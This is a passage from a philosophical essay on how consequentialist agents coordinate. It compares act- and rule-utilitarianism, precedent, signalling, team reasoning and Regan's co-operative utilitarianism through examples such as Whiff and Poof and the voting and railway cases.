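1,999*q* > 1 − *q*,

which means that *q* must be above 1/2,000. So she doesn't need to be reasonably sure that the others will vote. A very small chance is enough, because so much depends on her vote if they do. Schwarz thinks that Harsanyi made a common mistake by looking only at the most probable outcome and ignoring how much was at stake in the less probable one.

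Schwarz is right about the threshold, but it is hard to reach. Suppose each of the other 999 votes independently with probability *p*. The probability that they all vote is *p*⁹⁹⁹, which is above 1/2,000 only if *p* is above about 0.992. If each is 99.5 per cent likely to vote, the chance that they all do is about 1 in 150, and she should vote. If each is 99 per cent likely to vote, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000, and she should stay at home. So she needs to be very confident that each of the others will vote, unless their choices are correlated.

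Schwarz also objects that rule-utilitarians may not do better in practice. Some voters will be ill or forget, and one absence is enough to waste everyone else's effort. If at least one person is absent more than half the time, a group that always tries to vote will do worse on average than a group that stays at home. With 1,000 voters, this happens if each person has just a 0.07 per cent chance of failing to turn up. This is a good objection to the rule "always vote", but a weaker one to Harsanyi's theory, which tells people to adopt the rule with the best expected results. If absences are that common, the best rule may be to stay at home.

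A commenter on Schwarz's post raises the most serious difficulty for him by pointing out that "everybody votes" and "nobody votes" are both equilibria. If nobody else votes, one more vote achieves nothing and loses 1 unit. A society of act-utilitarians who have seen nobody vote in past elections could therefore keep abstaining, even though they would all prefer the measure to pass.

The commenter also found a third equilibrium, in which each person votes with a probability of about 0.992. Voting and staying at home are then equally good on average. But roughly 992 people go to the trouble of voting, and the measure passes only about once in 2,000 elections, so the group is worse off than if nobody had voted.

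Schwarz said he was tempted to require rational agents to aim for the best equilibrium, but admitted that standard decision theory contains no such requirement. He agreed that without it, a group of ideal act-utilitarians is not guaranteed to get the best outcome. So Harsanyi was wrong that act-utilitarians would vote only if they were reasonably sure everyone else would, but his main point still holds. If everyone in a group uses Harsanyi's method, they will reach the best equilibrium without needing a history of voting to make them confident in one another.

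### Hooker's rules and their costs

Harsanyi's definition is based on what would happen if people followed a rule. Hooker's rule-consequentialism also counts what it takes to get them to follow it. People internalise a rule when they become disposed to obey it, feel guilty about breaking it and resent others who break it. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it, and the best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation accepted it.

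The encyclopedia's numerical example shows how the burden of teaching a code can change which code is best. Suppose a simple code, A, would be worth *n* units once people had accepted it, and a more demanding code, B, would be worth *n* + 5. If teaching A takes away 1 unit and teaching B takes away 7, A is worth *n* − 1 overall and B only *n* − 2. A is therefore the better choice, even though people who followed B would produce better results.

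Hooker's test includes the difficulty of teaching a moral code to children who have not yet learned one, but not the difficulty of persuading adults to give up the rules they already have. Otherwise, a society that had taught people that women should be subservient to men could use the difficulty of unlearning that belief as a reason to keep it.

This makes Hooker's theory quite different from Regan's principle COP, which requires each agent to do its part in the best pattern of behaviour for everyone. COP selects acts for a particular situation, while Hooker's theory selects general rules that people can learn in advance. Regan deliberately set aside the results of people merely accepting a theory or trying to follow it, but Hooker counts them when judging rules.

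If the measure in the voting case needs only 501 votes instead of 1,000, the best pattern is for exactly 501 people to vote, which leaves the group with 1,499 units. Under COP, each voter should do her part in that pattern, but the voters face a role-splitting problem because any 501 of them would do and they have no way to agree on which. If everyone follows a general rule to vote, the group gets only 1,000 units because 499 people vote unnecessarily, but each person knows what to do. The rule can also work when some people disobey it. If only 900 people vote, the measure still passes and the group gets 1,100 units.

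When the measure needs all 1,000 votes, COP requires everyone to vote. Under Hooker's test, which uses an acceptance level of around 90 per cent, about 100 people do not accept the code, and one absence would defeat the measure. A rule requiring people to vote in such cases could lose 900 units and achieve nothing. Hooker's test applies to whole codes over many situations, so he would not reject a rule because of one case, but he could not recommend it just because it would work if everybody obeyed.

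Critics have long argued that rule-consequentialism must collapse into act-consequentialism. If stealing would do more good in some situation, the rule "don't steal, except in that situation" seems better than "don't steal". Adding every such exception would produce a code that required the same acts as act-consequentialism. But according to the encyclopedia, a rule with many exceptions is hard to learn, tempts people to think that an exception applies to them, and makes people less confident that others will follow it.

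Exceptions to a rule carry a further risk when agents are trying to match each other's choices. If both follow the rule "save JSON", they match. But if the rule is "save JSON unless CSV would suit this job better", each must guess how the other will judge the job, so the rule removes only part of the guesswork.

Hooker allows one broad exception, a rule requiring people to prevent disasters even if they must break other rules to do it. This answers the objection that rule-consequentialists would follow their rules however bad the results. The exception applies only when the difference in expected value is very large, so people still may not lie or steal just because it would do slightly more good. But "disaster" is vague, and agents that must act alike could disagree about when the exception applies.

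### Why follow a rule when breaking it does more good?

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued against rule-utilitarianism with the example of a man on a desert island who promises his dying friend that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, the man realises that a hospital could do more good with the money. If we have rules because they make people better off, it seems odd to obey one when you know that breaking it would make people better off still. Philosophers call this the incoherence objection, because rule-consequentialists seem to value good results when choosing rules but ignore them when judging acts.

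The objection has limited force against rules for agents that share a goal. Regan proved that if every agent follows a rule that produces the best possible combination of acts, no agent can do better by breaking it alone. An agent can do better by breaking the rule when others aren't following it, or when the rule doesn't produce the best combination.

In the role-splitting version of Whiff and Poof, for example, the simple rule "push" gives 3 instead of 4. Either agent could raise the result to 4 by breaking the rule alone, but if both break it, the result falls to 0. An agent therefore has good reason to break the rule only if it can count on the other to follow it.

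Hooker's own, more general reply is that rule-consequentialism consists of two claims: we should select rules by their consequences, and these rules determine which acts are wrong. Neither claim commits anyone to maximising the good with every act. A rule-consequentialist's basic motive could instead be to act in ways that are impartially defensible. Hooker defends the theory by arguing that it matches and connects our moral convictions better than its rivals do, rather than by starting from a duty to maximise the good.

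The encyclopedia acknowledges that Hooker's reply is less secure if the argument for rule-consequentialism starts from a commitment to judging things by their consequences. An operator who gives agents a rule so that they will complete more jobs starts from much the same commitment. The agents' only reason to follow the rule is that it serves this goal, so Hooker's reply can't explain why they should follow it when breaking it would serve the goal better.

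In *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, Rajczi accepts that Hooker has answered the usual incoherence objection but argues that a different version remains. Rule-consequentialism ranks rules by how much good they would produce, which suggests that more good is better. If good results give people moral reasons to act, people seem to have more moral reason to do what produces the most good than to do what the rules require. Rajczi therefore asks what could give people a decisive moral reason to follow the rules.

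One possible answer is that people matter, and that following the rules is a way of respecting this. Rajczi replies that the value of persons may give us reasons to help and not harm them, but that it is hard to see why it would give us a reason to follow whichever rules would maximise the good if everyone followed them. The philosopher Derek Parfit offered another answer, arguing that everyone could rationally will these rules to be universal laws. Rajczi thinks this could make the theory coherent, but would make its foundation Kantian rather than consequentialist.

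Rule-consequentialists can also say that the rules give us decisive moral reasons simply because they are the correct moral rules. Rajczi considers this consistent but unsatisfying. The fact that a kind of act usually does good doesn't explain why someone should do it when it won't. Smart compared doing it anyway to picking a man to play for Australia just because all his brothers had been picked. An explanation is especially needed when other people aren't following the rules, since the good results that justified the rules may never occur.

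Rajczi concludes that the objection counts against rule-consequentialism but does not refute it. Every major moral theory leaves some questions unanswered, so he thinks we should compare the theories as wholes.

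## Can agents that judge each act by its consequences coordinate anyway?

If it is hard to explain why an agent should follow a rule when breaking it would do more good, perhaps agents can coordinate without such rules. Each could judge its own act by its consequences, allowing for what the others will probably do.

In the first case of Whiff and Poof, the outcome is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does, so Whiff should push if he thinks Poof is more than 37.5 per cent likely to push. If he puts the chance at 40 per cent, pushing has an expected value of 4 and holding back 3.6. Whenever a mismatch is worth nothing, the threshold for aiming at the better match is the value of the worse match divided by the sum of the two, so it is always below 50 per cent. The footballers score 11 per cent of the time if both go right and 10 per cent if both go left, so their threshold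 for going right is about 48 per cent.

### Where the estimate comes from

An agent with no idea what its partner will do might treat both acts as equally likely. Pushing is then worth 5 and holding back is worth 3, so both agents push and get the best result. Regan rejects this argument, partly because what act-utilitarianism requires of Whiff depends on what Poof does and not on what Whiff believes. That matters less to an agent that has to choose, since it has only its beliefs to go on. But Regan also shows that the argument works only for certain payoffs. Suppose the outcome is worth 5 instead of 0 if Whiff alone pushes:

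| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 5 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

If each assumes the other is equally likely to push or hold back, Whiff pushes, because pushing has an expected value of 7.5 and holding back only 3. Poof holds back, because holding back has an expected value of 5.5 and pushing only 5. Together they get 5, which is less than they would get if both pushed or both held back. If each thinks one step further, Whiff predicts that Poof will hold back, so he holds back too, while Poof predicts that Whiff will push, so he pushes. They then get 0. Another step of reasoning brings them back to 5, and the outcome can keep alternating between 5 and 0 forever.

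If Whiff assigns equal chances to Poof's options, he also ignores what he knows about Poof. In the original case, Poof wants the same result and applies the same test, so he will push if he thinks the probability that Whiff will push is above 0.375. Whiff therefore has to estimate Poof's estimate, which depends on what Poof thinks Whiff expects of him, and so on without end. No step in this regress gives Whiff a probability to use. Each agent could be sure that the other will push, or each could be sure that the other won't, and either pair of beliefs would fit everything they know about the payoffs and each other's reasoning.

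Regan considers a flawed argument that Whiff should push. It assumes that because Poof always does what has the best consequences, he will match whatever Whiff does. If Whiff pushes, Poof will push and they will get 10, whereas if Whiff holds back, Poof will hold back and they will get 6. But Poof can do the best act in his actual situation without being disposed to switch if Whiff switches, especially as he can't see what Whiff does. If both agents were certain to match each other, each one's choice would settle the other's, which Regan finds very paradoxical.

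### Precedent

Hodgson argued that agents known to be act-utilitarians could not rely on one another. In reply, the philosophers David Lewis and Allan Gibbard looked for a starting point for coordination in what the agents already expect. *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider* describes Lewis's appeal to precedent. If agents have solved a similar problem before, whether by agreement, tacitly or by chance, each has reason to expect the others to solve the new one the same way. That reason is stronger when the two problems are more alike.

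If Whiff and Poof both pushed last week, and both remember it, each can assign a probability well above 0.375 to the other pushing again, so pushing has the best expected consequences. Each follows the convention because it is good evidence of what the other will do, without having to think that the precedent is binding, and would drop it if the evidence changed.

Even a convention of lying could let agents coordinate. Regan quotes Lewis's remark that consistent untruthfulness in English is the same as truthfulness in a language whose sentences mean the opposite. If there were only two formats and agent A always saved in the one it had *not* named, B could learn to rely on that. But B can't use a message that has no regular connection with what A does.

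Piper accepts that a precedent would help, but argues that people who all knew one another to be act-utilitarians could never establish the first one. Without a precedent, none of them has reason to expect any particular act, so none can work out which act would be best. She says that Lewis and Gibbard beg the question by assuming agents who already share a short list of options and the same information about the past. Without these, she argues, each agent would face an almost unlimited number of equally weighted possibilities.

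One possible reply is that people grow up with ordinary rules about honesty and promises before they become act-utilitarians, and could keep following them. But Piper argues that those rules had the best consequences partly because other people, who were not act-utilitarians, followed them. Once everyone is an act-utilitarian and knows it, that reason no longer applies. People would have to suspend expectations based on past behaviour until they knew which acts were best in the new conditions.

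Piper may be right that act-utilitarianism can't produce a precedent, but one can still arise by luck. Agents who can't work out the best act will do something anyway, and two agents choosing at random between two buttons will match half the time. Once they have matched, each needs only some tendency to expect the other to repeat the choice. Hodgson might object that act-utilitarians look only to the future, so past success gives them no reason to do the same again. Regan disagrees, and thinks it natural to expect people to repeat what has worked. That seems right, since nothing in act-utilitarianism stops an agent from learning from experience. Piper's point about the number of possibilities is harder to answer. With a hundred file formats to choose from, two agents picking at random might need many attempts before they first match.

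Precedent can also favour the worse option. Regan imagines that Whiff and Poof face the buttons twice. The first time, neither pushes. Before the second, they talk and agree to push. The agreement gives each a reason to expect the other to push, but it may not outweigh their experience of the first round. If each still thinks the other has only a 30 per cent chance of pushing, both hold back again.

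Regan holds that an adequate consequentialist theory should ensure that people have useful practices, not just permit the ones they already have. This is a reasonable demand, because without such a guarantee, agents can do well if they inherit a good convention but have no way to replace a bad one.

### Starting from a signal or an example

The philosophers Peter Singer and J. L. Mackie thought that agents who could communicate would not need a precedent. If a message makes the listener even slightly more likely to expect the speaker to act in a certain way, the speaker has slightly more reason to do so. The listener can foresee this, and their expectations reinforce each other. In Mackie's example, two people are about to collide on a pavement and one calls out, "Go to your left!" Both just want to get past, so the other has no reason to suspect a trick and goes left.

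Regan replies that Singer and Mackie haven't explained the first slight effect. In a society where nobody yet used speech to communicate, the listener would have better reason to think that the speaker was exercising his voice than communicating, or might ignore the remark. This objection is weak for agents that already share a language, and Regan admits that he would understand Mackie perfectly well. But he argues that this understanding would rely on an existing practice that act-utilitarianism did not guarantee.

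He makes a similar point about agreements. Keeping one more agreement may strengthen trust enough to justify some immediate loss if people generally keep theirs, but it achieves little if they generally ignore them. Norbert Hoerster suggested considering the results of keeping *all* one's agreements. Keeping them all might build trust among people who deal with one another often, though Hoerster accepted that it would not do so among strangers. Regan also doubts whether an agent can count on its later self to stick to the policy. If it can't, its earlier and later selves have the same problem as Whiff and Poof.

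Another proposal is for one agent to set an example that the others follow. In Barnes's case of the dictator, a revolt succeeds only if at least 500 of the 1,000 people rise up together. Jan Narveson suggested that someone should start the revolt by dashing through the streets with a gun. Regan points out that before the onlookers joined in, they would have to want the best result, know that the others want it too, and know that a successful revolt would do more good than harm. They would also have to know that the others know all this, and so on. If each onlooker thinks that the rest are selfish, for example, nobody joins and the rebel dies without starting a revolt.

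Even if the onlookers have all this knowledge, act-utilitarianism doesn't require anyone to go first unless their example would bring out another 499 people. And other people can see Narveson's rebel, which is an advantage that Whiff and Poof lack.

### Seeing the best joint result

Mackie also argued that agents could coordinate without any signal if they were rational and well-meaning, understood the payoffs, and knew all this about each other. Such agents, he wrote, "will act, even independently, as if their choices were concerted," choosing the acts that together produce the most good.

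Regan agrees that Whiff and Poof should obviously push, but denies that this follows from act-utilitarianism. If Poof fails to see this and holds back, act-utilitarianism requires Whiff to hold back too. The absence of a conflict of interest explains why the agents would want to coordinate, but not how judging each act separately would lead them both to push. Regan thinks Mackie overlooked this because he didn't notice that there could be a worse match that neither agent can improve on by acting differently alone.

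Appealing to symmetry doesn't help either. In the role-splitting version, Whiff and Poof get 4 if one pushes and the other holds back. They get only 3 if they reason that act-utilitarianism must require the same act of both because their positions are identical, and that the best act for both is to push.

Mackie's claim is believable as a prediction about people. Sugden says most ordinary people find games like this very easy. An agent deciding by expected value needs only a prediction. If Whiff thinks the chance that Poof will find pushing obvious is above 37.5 per cent, he should push.

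But people may find the answer obvious because they are not judging each act separately. Regan similarly suspected that act-utilitarians who relied on obviousness were unknowingly moving towards his own theory, in which agents do their part in a joint plan.

### Choosing what stands out

Gauthier tried to fill the gap by adding what he called the Principle of Coordination. Under this principle, if one equilibrium is better than every other for at least one agent and no worse for any, each agent should do its part in that equilibrium. Whiff and Poof should therefore both push. Gauthier thought the principle fitted the spirit of act-utilitarianism because it settles only cases that act-utilitarianism leaves open.

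In the railway case, however, meeting at either station is equally good. Gauthier's solution is to describe the options differently. Instead of choosing between the Midland, which stands out as the busier line, and the Great Central, each friend can choose between seeking the option that stands out and ignoring what stands out. Ignoring it means picking a train at random. If a successful meeting is worth 5 to each friend, the average results for each are:

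| | Friend seeks what stands out | Friend ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Traveller seeks what stands out** | 5 | 2.5 |
| **Traveller ignores it** | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The best result now comes when both friends seek what stands out, so under the Principle of Coordination they both go to St Pancras. Gauthier needed this extra step because he held that rational agents may use only information in the payoffs, and the payoffs don't include the number of passengers.

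Sugden thinks Schelling reaches the same answer more directly. Schelling's players realise that they need some shared clue, find one, and use it. Schelling considered this rational because it works, and because a theory of rational choice should do at least as well as people do without one. Sugden says Gauthier gives no argument against this view. Like Schelling's players, Gauthier's begin by asking what *they* need to solve *their* problem.

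Sugden mainly criticizes the Principle of Coordination itself. Each player would do best by following it if he expected the other to, but Gauthier doesn't show how a player who judges only his own act could come to expect this. The principle is a rule for how the players together can get the best result, whereas an act-utilitarian asks only what he himself should do.

In the redescribed railway case, though, the friends don't need the principle. Seeking what stands out is better if the other friend seeks it too, and no worse if the other picks at random. Suppose the friend has a 20 per cent chance of seeking what stands out and otherwise tosses a coin. He will then meet the Midland train 60 per cent of the time, so the traveller should take it.

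The best thing an act-consequentialist can say about matching games with equally good options may be that even a slight shared tendency can be enough for each agent to work out what to do. But Gauthier's table leaves out the possibility that the friend deliberately goes to meet the other train. Whether the traveller can ignore that possibility depends on what she knows about her friend.

### Committing in advance

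In *Initiating Coordination*, Weirich (2007) looks for a solution in what agents intend before they act. In his example, two players each choose High or Low. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. A player who thought his partner had more than a one-third chance of choosing High should choose High too. But Weirich says the players have no grounds for assigning any probability to each other's choices.

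Even so, they may know what they would have agreed to if they could have talked. Each could decide to do its part in that imagined agreement. If both know that they are disposed to decide this way, each can expect the other to choose High, and choosing High is then best.

Weirich argues that forming such a commitment can be rational. He contrasts ordinary rational agents with "hyperrational" ones, who never make an act more likely unless it is already the best one available. A hyperrational player can't form the intention to choose High, because High won't be the best choice until someone intends it. An ordinary rational player can judge the intention by its own effects. If his partner will foresee the intention and respond by choosing High, forming it does good, and carrying it out is then best.

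Weirich compares this to believing that you will win a contest when you know that confidence will make you perform well enough to win. You may adopt the belief because it is useful, but adopting it also gives you good evidence that it is true. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, by contrast, someone offers you a prize for *intending* to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not you then drink it. By tomorrow you will have no reason to drink it, so it is hard to see how you could rationally form the intention today.

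An act-consequentialist can accept much of this, since an agent can judge the forming of an intention by its consequences. But the partner has to foresee the intention. Weirich suggests that the player might announce it beforehand, or that everyone might know that at least one player is likely to start the coordination. He acknowledges that he doesn't explain how the agents acquire such knowledge.

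If Poof can foresee what Whiff will do, Whiff is in much the same position as an agent that moves first and is seen. If Poof can't, Whiff's private resolve won't change Poof's choice, and Whiff still has to estimate what that choice will be. So Weirich's solution works better for agents that know each other's dispositions well than for strangers.

### Do the two views come to the same thing?

Some philosophers thought it made no practical difference whether agents judged acts or followed rules. Sugden notes that when Hodgson wrote in 1967, many people regarded rule-utilitarianism as a special case of act-utilitarianism. David Lyons and Richard Brandt argued that a theory about general behaviour would require the same acts as act-utilitarianism.

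Lyons discussed the test "what if everyone in the same situation did the same?" If everyone crossed a lawn, they would ruin it, so the test seems to forbid crossing. But if few other people are crossing, Lyons would include that fact in the description of the situation. The question is then what would happen if people crossed only when few others did, and the grass might survive that. Once the description includes everything that affects the results, Lyons thought, the test and act-utilitarianism must agree.

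Regan objects that if an agent's situation includes what others do, changing one agent's act can change who is in the same situation. Suppose Poof holds back. If Whiff also holds back, they are in the same situation, because each has a partner who holds back. Both pushing would have been better, so holding back is wrong. If Whiff pushes instead, their situations differ, because only Poof has a partner who pushes. Whiff must then be judged alone, and pushing gives 0 when holding back would have given 6, so pushing is wrong too and Whiff has no right option. Regan shows that a different wording avoids this result and agrees with act-utilitarianism, but only because it never considers several people changing their acts at once.

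He also rejects Brandt's claim, using a theory that he takes to be essentially Brandt's. On this theory, an act is right if it conforms to some set of rules that would do as much good as any other set if everyone always followed it. In the first case of Whiff and Poof, one such set requires both to push no matter what. Another requires Poof to push no matter what, and Whiff to push if Poof does and hold back otherwise. If both agents follow either one, they get 10.

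Suppose Poof holds back. Whiff conforms to the first set if he pushes and to the second if he holds back, so both acts are right under the rule theory, whereas act-utilitarianism permits only holding back. The rule theory doesn't guarantee the best joint result either. If the roles in the second set are reversed, Poof can also justify holding back, and the two agents can then follow different ideal sets and get only 6.

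Harsanyi's way of distinguishing the theories also rules out the equivalence. If Whiff expects Poof to hold back, he should hold back too under act-utilitarianism, but he should push under rule-utilitarianism, which assumes that both will use the same strategy.

### Rules as guides

Regan thinks that act-utilitarianism and rule-utilitarianism still tend to converge in practice, because act-utilitarians use rules of thumb and rule-utilitarians allow for how people really behave.

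Rules can save an act-consequentialist the effort of deciding each time. Weirich describes a traveller who plans to take the train to Chicago. Once at the station, she will usually do better to carry on than to consider driving instead. A good habit is to reconsider a plan only when the likely benefit is worth the effort. An agent could treat the rule "save JSON" the same way.

An agent can also use a rule to predict what the others are likely to do. If an operator instructs Whiff and Poof to push, and each thinks the other is at least 40 per cent likely to obey, both should push. Promises can work the same way. Regan says that for act-utilitarians a promise conveys information and makes one pattern of behaviour stand out. It can do this even if nobody expects the speaker to keep it when breaking it would be better overall.

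But an act-consequentialist follows the rule only as long as his estimate of what the other agent will do supports it. If Whiff doubts Poof enough to put the chance that he will push at 35 per cent, pushing has an expected value of 3.5 and holding back has one of 3.9, so Whiff breaks the rule. If Poof knows that Whiff doubts him, he also has less reason to push.

This is also why the footballer was being reasonable when he questioned his coach. Being told to go right may make him confident enough that his teammate will go right, in which case he should too. But if he still thinks his teammate will probably go left, the instruction gives him no other reason to obey.

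## Can agents reason as members of a group instead?

The footballer and his coach disagree because they are answering different questions. The footballer asks, "Given what I expect my teammate to do, what should I do?" The coach, according to Sugden, is talking to both players and answering "What should *we* do?" Economists and philosophers call it team reasoning when an agent starts from the coach's question and then does its own part in the answer.

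### Choosing as a pair

Sugden calls Hodgson a founding father of this approach, because Hodgson saw that players could choose a combination of acts together instead of each choosing an act alone. A footballer who reasons this way might think:

1. We both want a goal.
2. We score 11 per cent of the time if we both go right, 10 per cent if we both go left, and never if we split up.
3. So the best thing for us is that we both go right.
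4. My part in that is to go right.

A team reasoner never has to estimate what his teammate will do, whereas a player who judged only his own act would have to. The economist Michael Bacharach gave the name Hi-Lo to games in which one way of matching choices is better for everyone than the other. The first case of Whiff and Poof is also a Hi-Lo game, and a team reasoner pushes because the best combination is for both to push.

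Team reasoners needn't care about each other any more than other people do. Sugden points out that the footballers' payoffs would be the same if each wanted only his own bonus for winning. So we can't tell from the payoff table whether two players will think as "we". Schelling's players start to think this way when they see that they share a problem.

One of Schelling's games, which Sugden retells with the two trains, shows how far such reasoning can go. The friends get 5 each if they meet, at either station. If they miss each other, a friend at St Pancras gets 1, because it is a slightly nicer place to be stuck. The two meetings are equally good, so looking for the best combination would not help the friends choose between them. But each friend can reason that the two of them need "an excuse, if not a reason" for singling out one station, that the small advantage of St Pancras is the only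 excuse available, and that they may as well use it.

People do well at games like these. Sugden reports that controlled experiments with financial incentives, including work he published with Mehta and Starmer in 1994, confirmed what Schelling had found by informally asking people. But a high rate of matching doesn't show how the players reasoned. In the St Pancras game, someone who considered only his own action and thought his friend equally likely to choose either station would also go to St Pancras, because it would be worth 3 to him on average and Marylebone only 2.5. The same assumption favours the option with the better match in Hi-Lo.

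An experimenter would need a game in which the two kinds of reasoning lead to different acts to tell them apart. The changed version of Whiff and Poof, in which the outcome is worth 5 if Whiff alone pushes, comes closer. If Poof reasoned as an individual and thought Whiff equally likely to push or not, he would hold back, while a team reasoner in his place would push. But if he expected Whiff to push, he would push too, so the experimenter would also have to find out what the players expected of each other.

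Gauthier resisted Hodgson's approach to coordination but took a similar approach to the prisoner's dilemma. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that rational people can co-operate in the dilemma by being disposed to co-operate with others who have the same disposition. Sugden considers this a form of team reasoning and thinks Gauthier should have applied it to coordination as well. That would have required less of the players, because a footballer who goes right with his teammate gives up nothing, whereas a prisoner who stays silent gives up a shorter sentence he could have had.

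Toby Ord's suggestion that the pair ought to push, even when neither agent alone ought to, fits well with team reasoning. If the pair does what it ought to do, the result is the best one, and neither agent has to follow a fixed method of deciding. In the comments on *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, the blogger replied that individuals, not sets, make decisions, so it was unclear to him what force an "ought" could have for a set. Team reasoning partly answers this, because each individual can ask what the pair ought to do and then do its part.

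But this works only if the partner reasons the same way. Suppose the footballer's teammate goes left unless he reasons as a member of the team. Then going right is better for the footballer only if his teammate is more than about 48 per cent likely to reason that way. The threshold is the same for a player who judges only his own act, but a player who reasons as a team member has to estimate how his teammate thinks. An agent that always did its part in the best plan for "us" would also have the main fault of following the best rule for everyone, because it would push even when its partner held back.

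### A theory that works for however many follow it

Regan thought that Schelling and Lewis had skipped this difficulty by assuming that everyone involved wanted to coordinate and understood the problem. He wanted a theory to be adaptable because an agent in the real world first has to find out who else is taking part.

A theory is adaptable if, in any situation, the agents who satisfy it produce the best result they could produce as a group, given what everyone else does.

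The dictator falls if at least 500 of his 1,000 subjects rise up. If 600 of them satisfy an adaptable theory and the other 400 will stay at home whatever happens, the 600 rebel, because they can succeed without help. If only 400 satisfy the theory and the other 600 will stay at home, the 400 stay at home too, because they can't succeed alone. Act-utilitarianism would also allow the group of 600 to stay at home in the first case, and a simple rule of rebelling would get the 400 executed in the second without bringing down the dictator.

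Adaptability covers every group of agents who follow the theory, from a single agent to everyone, so it includes both guarantees, PropAU and PropCOP, that Regan had used to test act-utilitarianism. The groups in between matter because a theory could work for one agent out of three, and for all three, yet let two of them settle on the worse of two matches once the third had dropped out.

### Why judging acts is not enough

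Most consequentialist theories have the form "do the act which ...". Regan calls theories of this form exclusively act-oriented. Under such a theory, one or both of Whiff's options in the first case of Whiff and Poof are acceptable, perhaps depending on what Poof does. Whiff satisfies the theory if he takes an acceptable option, whatever he was thinking at the time.

Regan proves that no theory of this form can be adaptable. Suppose there were one, and call it T.

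1. Imagine that Poof holds back. T must make at least one of Whiff's options acceptable.
2. Because T is adaptable, Whiff must get the best result he can whenever he satisfies it. With Poof holding back, he gets 6 by holding back and 0 by pushing. So holding back is the only acceptable option.
3. The same goes for Poof when Whiff holds back.
4. If both hold back, then, both satisfy T. But they get 6 when together they could have got 10, so T is not adaptable after all.

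The proof depends on T requiring nothing beyond the act. Regan shows this with a deliberately silly theory. Under it, each agent must push if his partner pushes. If his partner holds back, he must hold back too, but also move his finger farther from his button than his partner does. Two agents stuck at the worse match, where both hold back, can't both do this, so they can both satisfy the theory only by pushing. Nobody would want to live by this theory, but it is adaptable in this case.

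A better method of finding the right act would not fill the gap. Regan imagines a new theory that obliges agents to use an effortless and infallible method of finding what act-utilitarianism requires. Whiff and Poof could both use it perfectly and still both hold back, because holding back is the right act for each as long as the other holds back.

The argument also applies to voting, paying taxes and many other cases that consequentialists debate. It weakens the common practice of criticizing a rival theory by finding a case in which it goes wrong. Regan notes that every act-oriented theory must go wrong somewhere, so critics need to do more than find such a case.

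### Co-operative utilitarianism

Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, makes demands on how agents decide as well as on what they do. Each agent should:

1. identify the other agents who are willing and able to co-operate in producing the best result; and then
2. do its part in the best plan for the group made up of itself and those agents, given how everyone else will behave.

Suppose Whiff and Poof are both willing to co-operate. Each recognises the other as a co-operator, so the group has two members. Its best plan is for both to push, which gets them 10.

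Now suppose Poof is selfish and holds back because that suits him. Whiff recognises that Poof isn't available, so the group consists of Whiff alone. The best that one agent can do while Poof holds back is to hold back too, and they get 6. Only Whiff has satisfied the theory, and he has done as well as he could. The results compare with those of the other approaches as follows:

| Whiff's approach | Poof successfully follows the same approach | Poof holds back regardless |
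|---|---|---|
| Act-utilitarianism | 10 or 6 | 6 |
| The rule "push" | 10 | 0 |
| Co-operative utilitarianism | 10 | 6 |

An agent with no willing partners does what act-utilitarianism requires. Such an agent can still be said to co-operate, though this may sound odd. Regan quotes the philosopher Colin Strang on a lifeboat that needs a crew of two. If only one person volunteers, he can only stand ready, but he has done all that anyone could ask of him.

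Co-operation in this sense takes more than pressing the right button. Regan supposes that Whiff and Poof are both selfish, and that each would be better off holding back but wrongly believes he would gain by pushing. Both push, and they get 10 by luck. If instead both want to co-operate but Poof wrongly thinks that Whiff is selfish, Poof holds back and they fail. Whiff also has to be right about what Poof believes about him, and so on for each further level of belief.

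Regan requires less than common knowledge, which involves endless levels of knowledge about what others know. The agents must have good motives, understand the payoffs and know these things about each other. Beyond that, they only need to avoid false beliefs at higher levels, so two agents can co-operate even if neither has ever considered what the other thinks it thinks.

### Is the definition circular?

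The instruction to co-operate with whoever is co-operating seems circular. Whiff has to know whether Poof is a co-operator. But Poof counts as one only if he correctly identifies the other co-operators, so he has to judge Whiff correctly, and the correct judgment depends on whether Whiff has judged Poof correctly. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed the economist Roy Harrod's earlier version of the idea as either circular or self-contradictory.

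Regan builds a procedure that avoids the circle, after rejecting several that fail. In one of these, each agent checks only that the other is willing to cooperate. Poof is willing but mistakenly concludes that the best plan is for Whiff to push alone. Whiff follows the instructions perfectly and pushes, Poof holds back, and they get 0.

We could add a step at which each agent checks the other's work for mistakes. But Poof can go wrong here too, by deciding that Whiff has made a mistake when he hasn't. Poof then gives up on Whiff and holds back, while Whiff, who has found no mistake, pushes. A second check, to catch mistakes in the first, could itself go wrong and need a third, and so on forever. A single step that also checked itself for mistakes would be circular.

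The procedure that works runs roughly like this:

1. Begin by treating every other agent as a possible co-operator, and drop any who won't carry the procedure through and act on their own conclusions.
2. Work out what the dropped agents will do, and find the best plan for those who remain.
3. If any of those who remain has made a mistake so far, drop them and go back to step 2.
4. If any of those who remain is going back to step 2 for another round, go back as well, and drop the ones who are not. If everybody is stopping, do your part in the plan.

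The last step removes the need for endless checking. Whiff asks only whether Poof *is* stopping, not whether he is *right* to, so the answer doesn't depend on what Whiff himself ought to do. If Poof repeats the procedure, he might make a late mistake, so Whiff repeats it too in order to catch it. Regan proves that the procedure is not circular, always ends, and leads those who complete it correctly to recognise one another and get the best result open to them.

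The procedure lets two agents that have made no mistakes either both stop now or both go through it again, and doesn't determine which. Regan accepts this, and expects any plausible consequentialist theory to have a similar gap. His guarantee still holds, because two agents that stop at different times have not both followed the procedure correctly. But agents that can't watch each other deliberate could easily stop at different times.

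Ties cause a bigger practical problem. If several plans are equally good, Regan has each agent pick one provisionally, check whether the others have picked the same one, and try again if they have not. Two agents choosing between JSON and CSV cannot do this if neither can see what the other has provisionally picked. Regan concedes that this method is not remotely practical in most cases.

### Recognising a co-operator you cannot see

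Regan uses "identify" to mean only that an agent forms a true belief about who is co-operating. The belief may come from past experience, from watching the others or from a lucky guess, and Whiff may form it before Poof has done anything. So agents that cannot see one another's choices can satisfy co-operative utilitarianism, but the theory doesn't explain how they would arrive at the right beliefs.

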